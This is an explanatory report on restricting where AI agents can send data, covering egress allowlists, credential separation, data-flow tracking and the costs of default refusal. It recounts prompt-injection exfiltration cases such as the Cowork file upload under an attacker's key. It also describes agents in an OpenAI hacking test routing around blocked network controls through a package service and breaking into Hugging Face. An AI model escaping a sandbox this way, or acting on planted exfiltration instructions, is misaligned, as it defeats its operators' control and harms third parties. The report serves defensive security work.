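A more serious objection is that nearly every outbound request, including a web search, is irreversible under the strict definition. Agents search and fetch pages so often that Claude can't have been counting all of these. It probably counted actions that were both irreversible and important, which requires judging harm as well as whether someone can undo them. A company that held every request meeting the strict definition would soon be back to constant prompts.

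The company can still tell from the label that it must check a request before sending it, because a later review would be too late. To choose which requests to hold, it needs the other quantities in the rule. The example below uses invented figures. All the requests in it are irreversible, and the reviewer catches 90% of leaks.

| Request | p | L | p × L × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a public documentation page | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0.0009 |
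| Post a one-line test summary to the team's channel | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $0.045 |
| Upload a report to a server that the agent has never used | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $45 |
| Send the customer list to a supplier whom the user named | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $90 |

If a person's review costs $0.50, only the last two requests are worth holding for a person to check. An automated review costing $0.001 would also be worth running on the test summary.

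Nobody knows p and L this precisely, but a few facts are enough to tell most cases apart. These are whether the agent has read anything private in the session, whether the user named the recipient, whether the public can see the destination, and whether the owner could cancel what the request contains. OpenAI uses one such fact in its own network policy for Codex, allowing expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

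An attacker can exploit any such rule by making a leak look like the requests that nobody reviews. He can also split a secret across several requests, as in the Silent Egress experiment, so that each one seems to leak too little to justify a review. The checker can counter this by adding up what the agent has sent to that destination.

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action and prefers to make sure they can step in when it matters. In its data, experienced users let Claude Code run without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This approach suits a long editing job, where a user can stop the agent and restore the files. An outbound request usually finishes in less than a second, so a user can step in only if the software holds the request before sending it.

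## Limiting where an agent can send data

A company can avoid many of these reviews by letting agents send data only to destinations approved in advance. An egress proxy with an allowlist would have blocked the 10:04 upload to the wrong server without examining the report or waiting for a person to review it. An allowlist also stopped every attempted leak in the Silent Egress experiment.

### How an egress proxy handles a request

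OpenShell, software from the chip company NVIDIA, runs agents in sandboxes and sends their traffic through a proxy. The operator of the sandbox writes a policy that consists of named blocks. Each block lists some destinations and the programs that may contact them. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a request goes through these steps:

1. A program in the sandbox, such as curl, tries to open a connection, which goes to the proxy.
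2. The proxy identifies the program and the destination, and checks whether a single block lists both.
3. If no block does, the proxy refuses the connection and logs the host, port, program and reason.
4. If a block matches and the operator has marked the destination for inspection, the proxy decrypts the connection and compares each request's method and path with the block's rules.
5. The proxy forwards the requests that the rules permit and refuses the others.

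The 10:04 upload would have failed at step 3, before curl sent any of the report. The agent would then have read curl's error message and could have looked for the right address.

After step 2, the proxy passes the encrypted stream through unread if the operator hasn't marked the destination for inspection. It can then identify which server received the data, but not what the agent sent or where on the server it went.

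The check on programs lets an operator allow only the installers pip and uv to reach the Python package registry, which excludes curl. The check helps less when the listed program is general-purpose, because a block that lists curl permits almost anything that curl can send to that destination.

Rules for methods and paths can separate recipients who share a host, as the owners of Slack webhooks do. In OpenShell, the operator could limit posts to the team's own webhooks:

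```
openshell policy update team-sandbox \
  --add-endpoint hooks.example.com:443:read-only:rest:enforce \
  --binary /usr/bin/curl --wait

openshell policy update team-sandbox \
  --add-allow 'hooks.example.com:443:POST:/services/T000/B000/*' --wait
```

The first command lets curl make read-only requests to the host. The second also allows POST requests to addresses that start with the team's identifiers, and the `*` stands for one more part of the path, here the secret string. The proxy refuses a post to another company's webhook because its path is different. The read-only setting still permits GET requests to any path on the host. To permit only the posts, an operator can instead write that single rule in the policy file.

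The operator can change network rules while the agent is working. The proxy applies the new rules to the next request it inspects, but it doesn't interrupt an uninspected stream already under way. Removing a destination from the list may therefore come too late to stop a large upload.

Requests to the model can take a separate route that the operator configures elsewhere, but either way the operator has to permit them or the agent stops working. An allowlist therefore wouldn't have helped in NordLayer's case, where the agent sent passwords to the model's provider just by reading them. OpenShell's file restrictions might have helped, because an agent can't send the contents of a file it can't open.

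### Default internet access in coding agents

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run on OpenAI's servers or on the user's own machine. On OpenAI's servers, a setup script with full internet access first installs what the project needs. The agent then works without internet access unless the user has turned it on, as OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains. A user who turns it on can permit every domain, write a list from scratch, or start from a preset list of about 70 domains that developers commonly need. The user can also restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests.

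By default, the operating system blocks network access for commands that Codex runs on the user's machine, and Codex asks for approval when a command needs the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one setting that gives commands network access and another that sends their traffic through a proxy with an allowlist. The proxy is off by default, so a user who turns on only the first setting gives every command unrestricted access. If the proxy is on but no domains are listed, commands can't reach any outside destination.

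The local version can also restrict which HTTP methods an agent uses. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode that blocks POST, PUT and DELETE requests, even to domains on the allowlist. This mode also disables SOCKS5, a general protocol for relaying connections, because the proxy can't check whether traffic inside such a connection only reads data.

Permitting only GET requests reduces what an agent can change on ordinary sites, but it protects only weakly against leaks, because a GET request can carry data in its address. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) suggests permitting GET requests to a necessary API while blocking the POST and PUT requests that could exfiltrate data. That advice is sound only if the operator also trusts whoever reads the API's logs.

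Other products start from different defaults:

| Product | Default | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on OpenAI's servers | No internet after setup | An allowlist, or all domains |
| Codex on the user's machine | No network for commands without approval | An allowlist through the proxy, or everything |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | An allowlist recommended by GitHub | More hosts, a shorter list, or no firewall |
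| Vercel Sandbox | Everything | Listed domains only, or nothing |

GitHub says Copilot has a firewall because the agent could leak data, either by following planted instructions or by behaving unexpectedly. According to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), when the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed change so that a reviewer learns of the attempt. Vercel, a cloud company, sells its sandbox to developers who build their own agents and leaves them to restrict its network access.

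### Permitted domains that accept a stranger's data

An allowlist protects data only if the permitted destinations don't pass it to the wrong people. Within two days of its release in January 2026, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, showed how an allowlist can fail. By default, Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own API.

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a report by the security company PromptArmor, showed that a prompt injection in a document could make the agent upload a user's files to Anthropic. The upload used the attacker's key, so the files went to the attacker's account, where he could download them. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* adds that the planted text included an instruction to upload the largest file available.

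The domain was correct and belonged to Anthropic, which made the agent, but a domain doesn't identify whose account receives the data. A rule about paths wouldn't have helped either, because every customer uploads files to the same path and only the key in the request's header differs. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

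Lists of allowed domains often include one where an attacker can collect data, because many useful services let anyone open an account and store data. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* collects several examples. The email program Superhuman allowed images from the domain of Google's document service. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which saves data that arrives by GET, so an attacker could use a planted instruction to send the contents of a user's emails to their own form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. The default list for the browser in Google's Antigravity included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address that records every request sent to it.

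Codex's preset list includes google.com and github.com, where the PixelLeak agents published their screenshots. If the google.com entry also covers Google's document service, allowing only GET requests wouldn't stop an agent from sending data through Google Forms.

### The package service in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that their sandbox allowed them to use. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability in an environment with no direct internet access. They could reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran internally to supply software packages. Artifactory had its own internet connection for downloading those packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to make it send requests to other internet addresses.

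The filter on direct connections worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the outbound network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet on 9 July. The agent then went through Artifactory. Over the next four days, agents found exposed credentials online and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break into parts of the company's infrastructure.

Agents in training had already reached the internet through Artifactory by 26 May. When their activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access. It removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could send. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were reaching the internet again through a different flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but Artifactory was still connected to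 the internet.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that a program inside a sandbox can gain the reach of any permitted service it takes over. GitLab, which sells software development tools, advises companies to restrict a package service to the registries it needs, block its administrative functions, and watch for unusual traffic. The first measure would have limited the damage most directly, because a hijacked package service could then have reached only those registries.

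After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and initially denied all outbound access. Under its new design, high-risk work can't have internet access, either directly or through another service. If a task needs web pages, the agent may use cached copies. OpenAI enforces these limits at the sandbox and, independently, across the surrounding cluster of machines.

The cache will need strict rules of its own. On 26 May, agents used OpenAI's earlier web cache, which permitted some internet access, to create a project on Hugging Face, where they set up a small relay program that forwarded requests to other sites.

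A second layer helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. If each layer misses 1 in 100 forbidden requests, and the misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But if both layers permit the same package service, a request that exploits a flaw in that service gets past both.

### The filter flaw in Vercel Sandbox

In October 2026, AIR, an AI security start-up, reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how AIR's researchers exploited the way servers check digital certificates. A specially made certificate caused a permitted server to send a request carrying data to the attacker's server. The sandbox itself contacted only the permitted server, so its traffic looked normal.

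Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix and didn't yet know what the fix would be. It did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anybody had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out. AIR gains publicity from findings like this one, but Vercel's own bounty rules support treating the flaw as serious, because they count getting data past the firewall as a breach of the sandbox even if the attacker never escapes from the virtual machine.

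Anthropic's sandbox software had a simpler fault in 2025. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the software did not properly enforce network restrictions when the policy listed no permitted domains. A user who left the list empty to block everything might have had no working restriction. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. An operator could have found the fault by trying to reach a forbidden server from inside the sandbox. The same test wouldn't have revealed the flaw in Vercel's filter, which correctly refused direct requests.

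### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

Since a permitted destination can fail in all these ways, it helps to limit the data an agent has available to send. Agents often need a password or key to use a service, and the simplest way to provide one is to store it in a file or an environment variable. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out that every program in the sandbox can then read the key, and that malicious code can copy it elsewhere, where it can be used long after the sandbox has stopped.

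The alternative is to keep the key outside the sandbox and have the proxy add it. For example, an agent querying an internal database service sends its request without a key. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that the destination is the database service, adds the `Authorization` header and sends the request on. In Vercel's version, the operator specifies which headers to add for which domain. An agent that uploaded all its files and environment variables to a stranger would not leak this key, because the agent never has it.

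This can also reduce how long the key can be misused. If a hijacked agent can use the key only through the proxy, its access ends when the operator shuts down the sandbox.

Vercel's firewall can replace a header as well as add one, and replacing a header might have prevented the leak from Cowork. If a proxy had overwritten the attacker's key with the user's, the files would have gone to the user's Anthropic account. This would work only if the proxy replaced every header in which the service accepts a key.

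OpenAI uses a blunter method when Codex runs on OpenAI's own servers. The setup script can use secrets, but the software removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can't leak or use them. The setup script also has full internet access, so a malicious package it installs could steal the secrets before the agent starts.

An agent can probably complete nearly as many tasks with credential separation, since permitted requests still succeed. But it can also still misuse whatever access the proxy gives it, for example by reading the entire customer database and sending it somewhere else. Credential separation also doesn't protect data other than credentials, such as a customer list or medical record, which has to be inside the sandbox for the agent to work on it.

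### Tracking where data came from

For data that the agent does need to read, software can record where each piece came from and who may receive it. Suppose R(x) is the set of people entitled to receive x. When an agent combines a and b into a new text, the recipients must be entitled to both:

R(new text) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

The symbol ∩ means that only members of both sets remain. If anyone may read a manual but only the company's staff may read a test report, then only staff may receive a summary of the two. Before each request, the software checks whether the recipient is in the set of permitted readers. It would let the agent post the summary to the team's channel but block the agent from sending it to an outside server, even one on the allowlist.

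This is difficult with language models because a model can draw on anything in its input. Once an agent has read one confidential file, the software has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly containing part of that file. The agent could then not search the web or write to a customer, and most jobs would soon stop.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that avoids this by dividing the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, for example "find the meeting notes, extract the client's address, send him the document". The second reads the notes and extracts the address, but it can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks this record before each tool call.

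A planted instruction in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the first model never receives the notes. It could still make the second model return the attacker's address. But the interpreter would detect that the address came from the notes and that its owner wasn't allowed to read the document, so it could refuse to send the document or prompt the user.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. With its guarantees in force, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, or about one-twelfth fewer. A bank might accept that reduction for an agent that handles payments, but a developer whose agent fails several more times a day may prefer a less protected one.

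*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which also labels data but lets a single model keep planning as it works. The software stores restricted results and gives the model only a name for each, so the model can pass a result along without reading it. If the model needs a fact from a stored result, it can query a second model, which answers in a narrow form such as yes or no. This limits how much a planted instruction can influence the plan.

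Newer work, such as the file-tracking software by Hossain and colleagues, applies the idea to ordinary files. Its strict version blocks an action when the record of a file's sources is incomplete, which also stops some legitimate work. Coding agents will leave many gaps in these records, because they constantly run programs that read some files and write others without reporting how the two are related.

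Data-flow tracking can prevent leaks that an allowlist misses. In PixelLeak, many companies allowed connections to github.com, but software that had labelled the screenshots as internal could have refused to put them in a public repository. Tracking wouldn't close covert channels completely. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a program that contacts an outside server a number of times equal to a private number, so the server's owner can learn the number by counting the requests.

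The labels also can't show what should become public. Strict tracking would have blocked the whole public report in Cyberhaven's test, because the report drew on internal records. Someone would have had to approve particular figures for release, which is the same judgement the agents got wrong.

### What default refusal costs

Few coding tools track data yet, but many developers have already worked with blocked networks. Package installation often causes trouble, because some packages download more files while installing. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users report that installations failed because Codex had no internet connection after setup. One user got his project working by skipping the scripts that packages run during installation. This also improved security, because malicious packages often use these scripts to run their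 code, but packages that depend on their scripts may not work afterwards.

A permitted request can also fail. In another forum discussion, *Codex internet access not working*, a user had put OpenAI's API on the allowlist and still couldn't reach it. Another user said that programs written for Node, a system for running JavaScript, have to be configured to use the proxy. Such a failure looks like a faulty allowlist, but permitting more domains doesn't fix it.

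Somebody also has to write and maintain the list. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take some trial and error. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox, watching the log for refused requests, adding to the policy and repeating. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the default policy in at least an early version of OpenShell worked with Claude Code but blocked Codex's requests to its own model until the operator wrote a complete policy.

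This cycle tends to make lists longer, because people add missing domains to fix errors but have no error to prompt them to remove domains they no longer need. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had an unneeded domain on its list of sites from which its AI agent's messages could load images. Willison recounts that the domain's registration had expired, so security researchers registered it and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on the links its agent produces.

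An operator could instead decide on each new destination as it comes up. *Network Policies* explains that NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which uses OpenShell, holds any request to an unlisted destination until the operator approves or denies it. This keeps the agent from failing without explanation, but the operator again has to answer approval prompts, which people stop reading carefully after the first few dozen.

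Users who find all this too troublesome can usually switch it off. GitHub lets them disable Copilot's firewall entirely, and a single option in Codex removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. A strict list may therefore protect fewer people than a looser one. Roughly,

share of leaks stopped = share of users who keep the restriction × share of leaks it stops for them

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a strict list stops 95% of leaks when it is on, but 40% of users switch it off, while a looser list stops 70% and only 5% switch it off. The strict list then stops 57% of all leaks (0.60 × 0.95) and the looser one 66.5% (0.95 × 0.70). This calculation assumes that, without a list, users who switch it off would have leaks as often as those who keep it on. In practice, the users who switch it off may be those whose agents contact the most outside services, which would make the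 strict list do even worse.

An employer can take some of this choice away from users. Codex, for example, lets administrators impose network rules centrally. But a developer who can't get an installation to work on a company machine may move the project to a personal one, where the company has no proxy or log.
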